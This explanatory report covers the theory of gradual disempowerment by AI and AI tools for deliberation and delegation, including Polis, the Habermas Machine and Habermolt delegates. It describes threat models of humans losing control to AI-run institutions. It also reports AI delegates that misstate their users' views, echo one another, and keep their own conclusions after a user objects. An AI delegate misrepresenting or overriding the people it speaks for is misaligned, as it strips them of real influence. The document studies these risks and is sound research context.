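# AI-assisted democratic and deliberative tools against gradual disempowerment

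## The risk and the proposed remedy

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, who contrast it with the scenario more common in writing on AI safety, in which AI systems seize control abruptly. They argue for a view and report no experiments, and they published a version the same year at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

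"Gradual Disempowerment" lists better democratic processes and AI agents that act for individual people among its remedies. Tools of both kinds already exist to support deliberation, in which people exchange reasons, and may change their views, before making a collective decision. Some summarise or reconcile what large numbers of participants write, and others send an AI agent to speak or vote for someone who is absent. Whether such tools could preserve human influence depends on how people would lose it.

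### How people lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people tolerably well. People exert explicit influence when they deliberately vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions depend on their work, taxes or cooperation. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every large society so far.

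Tax systems in advanced economies rely mainly on labour income and to a lesser extent on consumption taxes, according to the economists Korinek and Lockwood in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. *The future of tax policy* (2026), also by Korinek and Lockwood, puts labour's share of US federal tax revenue at about three-quarters. A government that relies on taxing labour has a fiscal reason to want its people healthy, educated and employed, even if it doesn't care about re-election. It also needs people who can refuse to cooperate to staff its offices, police and army.

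If AI comes to do most paid work more cheaply than people can, wages and the taxes on them would shrink, while the government would collect taxes on the growing profits of AI companies. A citizen's illness would no longer lower revenue, and spending on schools would bring the treasury no return. Citizens would lose the implicit influence they had because the government relied on taxing their work, even though nobody set out to remove it.

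Votes carry weight partly because people could stop working, withhold taxes or refuse orders if a government ignored the result. Once AI systems generate the revenue and do the work of administration and policing, those threats lose most of their force, and a government that still holds elections risks less by narrowing what they decide. This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit influence to weaken along with implicit influence.

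The researchers also argue that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Losses of human influence in one part of society also make losses elsewhere more likely. Eventually, in their account, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to secure their own subsistence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Because this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, they hold that alignment in the usual sense, getting each AI system to do what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent it.

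In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a commentary for the US think tank ITIF, Long (2026) argues that the worry about a shrinking tax base is likely overstated and advises policymakers not to change what they tax on the assumption that labour income will fall. If labour does keep its share, the government in the example still needs its citizens, and the argument fails at this step. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role.

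### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already fund themselves from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) traces the modern use of the term to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state help generate the wealth, while the majority are involved only in distributing or using it. Both argued that a government with this kind of income does not need to raise taxes and so becomes less accountable.

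The statistical evidence that oil hinders democracy is fairly strong. Ross reports that no country with high oil and gas income has made a successful transition to democracy since 1960, and a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 246 estimates found that the negative effect was robust. The evidence is strongest that oil helps existing autocracies avoid democratising, and weaker that it turns established democracies into autocracies. The comparison therefore offers less support for a prediction about Germany or the United States than it first seems to.

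The cause is also in doubt. Ross finds no consensus on the mechanism, and minerals other than oil mostly don't show the same pattern, which is hard to explain if freedom from taxation is the whole cause. Victor Menaldo rejects the resource curse altogether and proposes an "institutions curse", in which weak institutions lead countries to depend on resources and also produce the ills that others attribute to oil. If he is right, a country with sound institutions might live on AI profits without neglecting its people.

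In another respect, AI may be more dangerous than oil, because an oil-funded ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, whereas AI could replace those too. Beblawi's condition that few people help produce the wealth would also fit an automated economy better than it fits most oil exporters.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use the state to protect themselves from changes in the economy, because the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend money on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. The rules they win increase their profits, and the government in the example has its own reason to grant those rules because it now depends on those profits for revenue.

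Culture could also contribute to disempowerment, though less obviously. Societies have so far had to favour ideas that kept their members alive and productive, because a group whose beliefs stopped people from working would fall behind. This pressure disappears when AI does the work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and if that material persuades voters that it is wise to hand decisions to AI, they may vote to do so.

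This coupling explains why fixing one part of the system can damage another. The usual proposal for people who lose their wages is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour, which seems sound fiscal advice if labour income is disappearing. Yet this gives the state the revenue structure of a rentier state, with households depending on the government for their income and the government depending on AI companies for its own. People then rely entirely on the political system for protection, and their only remaining influence over it is a vote with little leverage behind it. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless include taxes on AI revenue among their proposals.

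### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, offers a sociological criticism of gradual scenarios. Jedlička observes that each loss in these scenarios makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts the trend. Actual societies do resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters made AI an issue in their union's 2023 dispute. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of labour protection and social security, may absorb job losses in ways the United States does not, and China's government can control deployment directly. Different national paths, some of them violent, then seem more likely than a single worldwide decline.

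This is a serious gap in the model, though it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that coordination would become harder because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and AI would give states new ways to influence what people believe and do. They also expect automated security forces to make a revolt unlikely to succeed. Jedlička fairly objects that they assume this last point and barely explore open conflict.

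A strike is explicit influence, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could bargain over AI in 2023 because studios could not yet make films without them. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may organise better than weavers did. That advantage lasts only as long as someone needs their skills, so resistance should be strongest early on, when the losses are still small and hard to see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how governments might miss this early period by focusing on visible emergencies while the slow decline continues. Elections carry on, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. This scenario for the coming decades is not evidence that governments must behave this way.

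Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, raises a different doubt. Davidson argues that people own the capital, so when wages vanish the income still goes to humans. If AI systems do what their operators want, he sees no reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies should lose control. He thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely, and guesses that it is about ten times as probable as the disempowerment of everyone under well-aligned AI. The distinction matters little for most citizens, since they would still lose their influence over a state that lives on AI profits and answers only to a handful of owners and officials.

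Davidson also suggests postponing work on the problem, since a gradual risk leaves time to respond and AI will help with the response. But people who wait may have less leverage by the time they act. Davidson accepts that many of the political oversight problems in the paper look real, but thinks that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could fix them. Kulveit and colleagues include such AIs among their remedies but don't claim that they would be enough.

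### The proposed responses

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. One is to measure the loss, for instance by tracking how much economic activity and how many decisions still involve people. Two of the six, Douglas and David Duvenaud, have since taken an early step towards this with other researchers in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowering patterns in real use of AI models. The study covers single interactions, which they distinguish from the more permanent and structural loss described in 2025. They link the two by suggesting that if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values, and still outcompete people working alone, more and more of the economy's output will depart from those values too.

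Another kind of response limits AI influence directly, through required human oversight, restrictions on what AI systems may own, or taxes. Competition discourages such limits, because a company or country that adopts them may lose to one that does not. The most ambitious kind is research on system-wide alignment, meaning how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems, not just individual models, working for human ends.

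The remaining kind aims to strengthen human influence, and under it the researchers make six proposals:

- faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes;
- requirements that AI systems and their outputs stay understandable, so that people can still find their way in law, science and public institutions;
- AI delegates that speak for people's interests with high fidelity and can keep pace with the competition that is displacing people;
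- institutions that would still serve people after they had stopped needing them;
- better forecasting, along with tools for cooperation and bargaining;
- research on how people relate to larger systems made up of many agents.

The rest of this report covers the democratic processes and the AI delegates. Both appeal because they try to raise human capacity to the speed and scale of automated institutions, whereas limits on AI would have to slow those institutions down.

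*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), which cites gradual disempowerment as one reason to want democratic control of AI, explains the adjectives used in the first proposal. A process is representative when its decisions reflect the population concerned, and robust when it withstands hostile behaviour and less-than-ideal conditions. The paper assesses these qualities separately from how much power the process has. At the lowest level of power, a democratic process only informs an authority. At a higher level, its decisions take effect unless the authority vetoes them, and above that they are binding. The government in the example could therefore ignore even an excellent consultation if it had only the lowest level of power.

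Kulveit and colleagues' proposals mention neither Polis, an online system in which people vote on one another's statements, nor the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group can accept. Developers built Polis to map patterns of disagreement and the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground. The claim that either could protect against gradual disempowerment is an inference, and nobody could have tested it yet in an economy that does not need people. Even in principle, the protection would be limited, because such tools add to citizens' explicit influence without making the state more dependent on them for revenue.

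The researchers make only modest claims for their own list, writing that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that research on remedies is still in its "beta" stage. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) expects personal AI representatives to help only marginally.

### Mediators and delegates

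Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, distinguish AI mediators, which summarise or reconcile the views of people who take part themselves, from AI delegates, which speak, bargain or vote for people who are not present. They class both Polis and the Habermas Machine as mediators.

The government in the example might ask the public how to spend its tax on AI profits. With a mediator, each citizen writes an opinion, reads the system's synthesis of everyone's opinions, and responds. The system can handle any number of contributions, but as Low and colleagues point out, citizens must still read, write and return, so human attention limits participation. A delegate removes that limit by learning a citizen's views in advance, perhaps through an interview, and then taking part in this consultation and in hundreds of others that the citizen may never hear of.

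Low and colleagues distinguish delegates from simulations, in which AI models imitate a population to test an idea and the people imitated cannot see or correct the result. A delegate's user can inspect what it said and change it. That safeguard matters because an absent citizen whose delegate has misjudged their view on the AI tax will find out only by checking afterwards, whereas a participant who reads a mediator's summary can object immediately.

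## Tools that help many people find common ground

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among democratic goals: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think an issue through. A referendum on how to spend the AI tax would achieve equality and inclusion without much deliberation. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative group meets to study a question, achieves equality and deliberation but has room for few people. Online forums admit anyone and allow argument, but organised interests can dominate them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI mediators could ease these trade-offs in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

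### Polis

Polis can involve large numbers of people because each participant has to do very little. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who built the system, describe how it works. An organiser posts a question, and participants respond with short statements, ideally of one idea each. Polis shows these statements one at a time to the other participants, who can agree, disagree or pass. Organisers have some control over the agenda, since they can add opening statements and screen new ones before others see them.

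Polis keeps the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people never see most of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would bunch together in the middle of the results.

If there are 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space with 200 dimensions. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two directions in which the votes vary most and projects the points onto them. The result is a flat map on which people who vote alike tend to be close together. People who have voted on few statements tend to land near the centre, so Polis moves them outwards. Someone who has voted on 50 of the 200 ends up twice as far from the centre as they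 would otherwise be. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, using whichever number separates the groups best. It needs no information about anyone's party, age or income.

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

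Passes count as votes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted yet and keep two or three early votes from producing an extreme value.

Suppose 150 people join a consultation on the AI tax, and Polis finds one group of 100 and another of 50. Everyone votes on two statements. One calls for cash payments to every household, and the other calls on the government to publish how it spends the money.

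| Statement | Group of 100 | Group of 50 | Total agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | 90 agree: 91/102 = 0.89 | 10 agree: 11/52 = 0.21 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Published accounts | 65 agree: 66/102 = 0.65 | 33 agree: 34/52 = 0.65 | 98 | 0.42 |

Cash payments would narrowly win a simple count, but published accounts score more than twice as high because about two-thirds of each group supports them. Polis also identifies statements that set a group apart. Cash payments would be a good candidate because members of the large group are about four times as likely as the others to support them.

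Both groups affect the score equally even though one is twice the size of the other. This protects a minority that the clustering has identified, but not one whose members are scattered among larger groups. A small group can also give a popular statement a low score by voting against it together. Scores fall as the number of groups rises. Support of 65% in every group gives a score of about 0.42 with two groups and 0.12 with five. Organisers can therefore use the score to rank statements within a consultation, but not to compare one consultation with another.

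Polis also influences which statements collect votes, because it is more likely to show people statements that already have support, help place voters on the map, or are new. The formula multiplies the priority of a statement with no votes by nine, then squares the product. The multiplier falls to two after 15 votes. Without this boost, it would be hard for late statements to collect as many votes as early ones.

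Polis supports only part of deliberation, however, because an agree or disagree vote does not record the reasons behind it. Two participants may cast the same vote against cash payments, one because they would make households dependent on the state and the other because they would be too small. Tessler and colleagues point out that tools of this kind can do little to process the meaning of what people write and may miss the reasoning behind their views.

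### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to work directly with people's reasons. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their account, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports a series of experiments with it.

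Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many candidate statements for the group. Another model, trained on human preferences, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the system samples 16 drafts, keeps the winner, and repeats this until it has four winners.

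The members then rank those four statements themselves. Each member writes a private critique of the winner, the machine drafts revised statements in response, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the two winners. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins. Sometimes there isn't one. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

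- four prefer A to B and B to C;
- three prefer B to C and C to A;
- two prefer C to A and A to B.

Statement A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the victories form a circle. The Schulze method finds the strongest chain of victories from each statement to each of the others. A chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because any chain from B back to A must include C's 5-to-4 victory, so A wins. The researchers wanted a rule under which very similar drafts do not split the vote, since a language model can easily write the same thing several times.

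### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and used versions of Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate, with a promised bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time.

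The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs' but saw no difference in how fairly the two summarised the opinions. The machine's advantage in speed was much larger, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

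The researchers measured agreement on a question by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. After deliberation with the machine, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In a further 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same, so reading other people's opinions does not seem to explain the change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation may bring people together even without AI. Participants reported no change in their own opinion in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%.

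Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group. In an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their critiques seem to have given them more than proportional influence over the wording. But the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did, growing in 29 to 32% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%.

In 2023, the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions and heard no expert testimony. Agreement again rose within groups, and on some questions the views of separate groups shifted in the same direction. Views on Brexit did not change, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing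 the prison population rose from 60% to 75%.

On asylum, a minority position became a majority one, so any slant in the machine's drafts could matter a great deal. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved. That is reassuring, though a test in an assembly of 200 people could easily miss a small effect. No policy depended on the answers either. In the 2026 assessment, they call it an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and they note that participants could learn to misstate their views to pull the result their way.

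### Stronger protection for minorities

The extra weight for minorities was an average across many groups, and the voting rule doesn't guarantee it. Chooi and colleagues call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian". In their example, a language model produces 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the rule treats them much like a single draft, and the insulting draft wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

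They propose choosing statements from the "proportional veto core", a concept that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. Two dissenters in a group of five are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the possible alternatives. To find an acceptable statement, the five members can take turns striking out the drafts they like least, each removing slightly less than a fifth of the total. Any draft left after all five turns is acceptable. This rule protects any set of people who share an objection, whereas Polis's score protects only the groups that its clustering finds.

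In simulations, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could choose statements well outside the veto core. ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the voters' preferences, so we can't infer from the simulations how often this would happen in real groups. The proposal also makes the choice of language model more important, because a coalition's power to block depends on what share of the drafts it prefers, and the model determines which drafts are common. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. In a consultation on taxing AI companies, voters might well object if one of those companies supplied the model.

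### From five people to a thousand

The 2024 experiments used small groups, in which human mediators can still compete with the machine. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could be split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where their view was left out.

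The assessment, co-written by several people who helped to build the machine, presents this as a proposal that still needs testing. It warns that aiming for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, and that it is already hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them a weaker vote in the simulated election without anyone noticing. The designers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. That would take more of participants' time, which Low and colleagues hope to avoid by using delegates.

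### Is agreement the right aim?

Some critics object to the designers' choice of consensus as the goal. In the abstract of *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement it produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the aim around which people should organise it. On this reading, a system that searches for the text most people will endorse could interfere with participants' freedom to work out their positions together.

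Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design gives people a secondary role. They write opinions and rate statements in private, while the machine reconciles their views. A language model also generated the questions for discussion, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the machine would handle the angriest disputes.

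Suppose a group is divided over whether to tax AI companies heavily. Everyone might endorse a statement that the tax should be "fair and support innovation", but that statement would leave the government free to do as it liked. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. By that measure, the empty statement could count as a success.

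The designers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. Tessler and colleagues define it as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, which can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. People might also accept an outcome they dislike because the process was fair. The designers intend the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding policy.

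This answers part of the objection, since a clear account of a disagreement can be more useful than a forced compromise. But the machine still selects drafts by predicted preference, and members of a divided group may prefer a vague statement to a frank one. Zaghouani proposes that every draft name the conflicts that remain and link its phrases to the contributions behind them, and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. These requirements would make the empty statement about the tax harder to produce, but Zaghouani offers them as a blueprint and has not yet shown that they work.

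### Public input into an AI model

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that seeks to give the public a say over technology, has used Polis to influence an AI system. It worked with Anthropic, an AI company that trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. In 2023, the two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions for choosing the better of two answers.

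About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, though the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public's principles had considerably changed the behaviour of an experimental model, but Anthropic decided how much of that change to carry over into its product.

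The Collective Intelligence Project has since turned to a wider public. Its Global Dialogues, which continued through 2025 and 2026, ask people in many countries what they want from AI and what worries them. Companies and governments can learn from the answers but don't have to follow them.

### Who acts on the results

Taiwan gave Polis its most prominent role in government. Volunteers from the country's civic technology community built vTaiwan after a minister called for a platform on which the whole nation could deliberate. vTaiwan used Polis in consultations on regulating Uber and Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Small and colleagues consider the work in Taiwan their most consequential with a government and say that Polis has directly affected legislation. Polis later became part of a successor platform, Join, and they say half of Taiwan's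 citizens subscribed to it.

They are describing their own product, and a large number of subscribers does not mean the government follows their advice. vTaiwan could make recommendations, but officials and legislators decided what to do with them, so its influence depended on having people in government who wanted to listen.

Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, has tried to reduce this dependence. It uses digital tools to gather the public's ideas on policy, and it has won seats in parliament, so it can submit proposals itself without waiting for a ministry to take an interest. It still needs other parties' votes to pass laws, and its politicians still choose which ideas to pursue. But voters can punish them for ignoring the public, whereas vTaiwan's users had no similar power over the officials who read their recommendations. Voters' power would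 weaken under a government that no longer needed its citizens.

Elsewhere, governments mostly use AI to analyse what citizens send them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 study with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined 50 cases from 22 countries. Tools that analyse contributions, answer citizens' questions or translate were the most common, and most governments had adopted AI through pilots or on an ad hoc basis. According to the chapter on these tools, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, its findings do not apply to all uses of AI in participation. Its examples show that Polis can attract many participants. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation in 2024, and about 6,000 Austrians commented on draft recommendations from a citizens' climate assembly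 in 2022.

AI can make public consultations cheaper for governments to analyse. In the United Kingdom, a consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months to analyse. The government's AI unit has built a tool, Consult, that sorts responses into themes, and the OECD reports an estimate that using it in every consultation would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. In tests, the tool had trouble spotting themes missing from its list, so analysts would still need to look for unusual arguments.

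Lower costs help a government that wants to listen and lacks the staff, but they make little difference if it does not intend to act on what it hears. The OECD interprets the research as showing that AI cannot repair this gap between participation and decisions. Many citizens doubt that their governments will respond. In the OECD's 2023 survey, slightly more than one in three people thought their government would change a policy that most of the public opposed. Fewer than one in three expected it to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and both figures had fallen since 2021.

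## AI delegates that speak and vote for a person

Even a good mediator takes up its users' time. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) reports that volunteers who tested the Habermas Machine spent about an hour on three questions. At that pace, answering 100 questions a year would take a citizen about 33 hours, and a government that used AI to make decisions quickly could ask far more.

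In 2018, before today's language models existed, César Hidalgo proposed letting software speak and vote for people, an idea he called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explains its appeal. Voters in an election must choose between whole programmes, including the parts they dislike, while a personal agent could give its user's view on each policy separately, as often as anyone asked.

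### One user's path through Habermolt

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website on which AI delegates deliberate for their users. Suppose a nurse joins and wants the AI tax to fund hospitals rather than cash payments. The delegate first interviews the nurse and saves what seems important in a text file that serves as its memory.

The choice of questions already affects which view a person expresses. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

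The delegate looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the nurse sets and joins those it judges it has enough information about. If it finds one on the AI tax, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory, without consulting the nurse. The nurse can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews the nurse about the topic.

Delegates can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose consensus statements. Each delegate ranks the proposals, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. Deliberations have no fixed end. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates next visit, so the winner can depend partly on rankings that no delegate chose.

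The nurse can change the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the nurse the action most likely to have misrepresented them. An AI model selects that action by comparing the delegate's actions with the delegate's memory, so it would probably miss a mistake in the memory itself.

### What happened on the platform

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 delegates. Low and colleagues could not directly observe whether the delegates' opinions were faithful, so they measured how much opinions in the same deliberation resembled one another. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, where a higher score means the texts are more alike.

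| How the delegate produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| On a system that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote from memory began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the delegates were falling back on what the language model tends to write about a topic. Delegates that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied.

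Similarity between delegates' opinions is a rough measure of how faithfully they represent their users, since people who agree should have delegates that agree. The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Still, giving delegates more information did not seem to help. Across 772 opinions written from memory, those based on longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15).

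Users rarely corrected their delegates. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt delegates had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and Duys think people will not check when the outcome changes nothing, which would make Habermolt a poor guide to how people would behave if the outcome decided the AI tax.

Those who did complain often wanted their delegate to sound less certain. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Habermolt's instructions may have caused some of this certainty, because they require delegates to state a clear position and forbid words such as "however". Another user objected to an argument for world government because Soviet central planning had failed. The delegate added the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

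Correcting the memory changes the delegate's future statements but not those it has already made in other deliberations. If the delegate has misstated the nurse's view of public spending in 40 places, the nurse must find and fix each one. A more useful delegate can create more of this work.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges estimated which statements each delegate would prefer to a simple AI-written summary, and rated how concrete the statements were from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Habermolt's winning statements did best on preference, beating the summary in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for concreteness.

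A statement from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that delegates would not recognise such a statement as their own, but their two judges disagreed. One preferred it to the summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so the drawback of being specific may be large or quite small. No user rated any of the statements.

### A test based on the outcome

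Jarrett and colleagues propose a stricter definition of fidelity. A delegate represents someone well if the group reaches an outcome as good for its members as the one it would have reached with that person present. The delegate may use different words, provided the differences don't affect the result. In simplified form, they measure the failure of a set of delegates as:

gap = the largest difference between (expected payoffs with the people) and (expected payoffs with their delegates)

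A payoff is how much a participant values the outcome. "Largest" means the delegates must do well under every decision procedure and every way of valuing outcomes in the test. A gap of zero means the substitution leaves nobody worse off on average.

Suppose seven people vote on using the AI tax for cash payments. The nurse would vote against, but their delegate wrongly votes in favour.

| How the other six vote | With the nurse | With the delegate | Outcome |
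|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 2 against | 4–3 for | 5–2 for | Unchanged |
| 3 for, 3 against | 4–3 against | 4–3 for | Reversed |

The delegate makes the same mistake both times, but it matters only in the close vote. A delegate with very little information about its user could therefore pass a test based on one-sided votes.

With many delegates, it also matters whether they err in the same direction. Suppose delegates vote for 1,000 citizens, of whom 520 favour a proposal and 480 oppose it. If one delegate in ten on each side votes wrongly, most of the errors cancel out and the proposal still passes with 516 votes. If only supporters' delegates make errors, at the same rate, the proposal fails with 468 votes, even though there are about half as many errors. The similar opinions on Habermolt are worrying because a model that pulls everyone's delegate in one direction can change a result that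 scattered errors would not.

To test whether faithful delegates were feasible, Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write people's critiques of draft statements. They used records from 1,828 participants who had worked with the Habermas Machine, then tested the models on 462 others. The models could see each person's original opinion, which made the task easier than it would be for a Habermolt delegate working from a general memory.

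The untrained models noticeably lowered participants' predicted agreement with the final statement. The trained ones caused little or no loss, even when they replaced everyone in the group. When the researchers replaced only one person, a separate AI judge rated the resulting statements about equally close to the originals, whichever model had written the critique. The researchers attributed this to the mediator, which tended to ignore critiques that differed from the rest. A poor delegate for someone with an unusual objection could therefore pass the test, because the mediator would have ignored the real person too.

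An AI model also estimated the agreement scores. Jarrett and colleagues accept that only people's endorsement can settle whether a delegate is faithful. They built their delegates to simulate deliberations and do not recommend them as substitutes for accountable human decision-makers.

### Do delegates vote as their users would?

A more direct test is to ask people how they would vote and compare their answers with the delegate's. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) separates this individual fidelity from matching a group's totals. The totals can be nearly right even when many individual votes are wrong, as with the 1,000 citizens above.

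High accuracy scores can also mislead. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI imitations of real people, built from detailed personal data. Their accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for imitations given only each person's demographics. The personal details therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they helped somewhat in predicting how people differed from one another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own priors.

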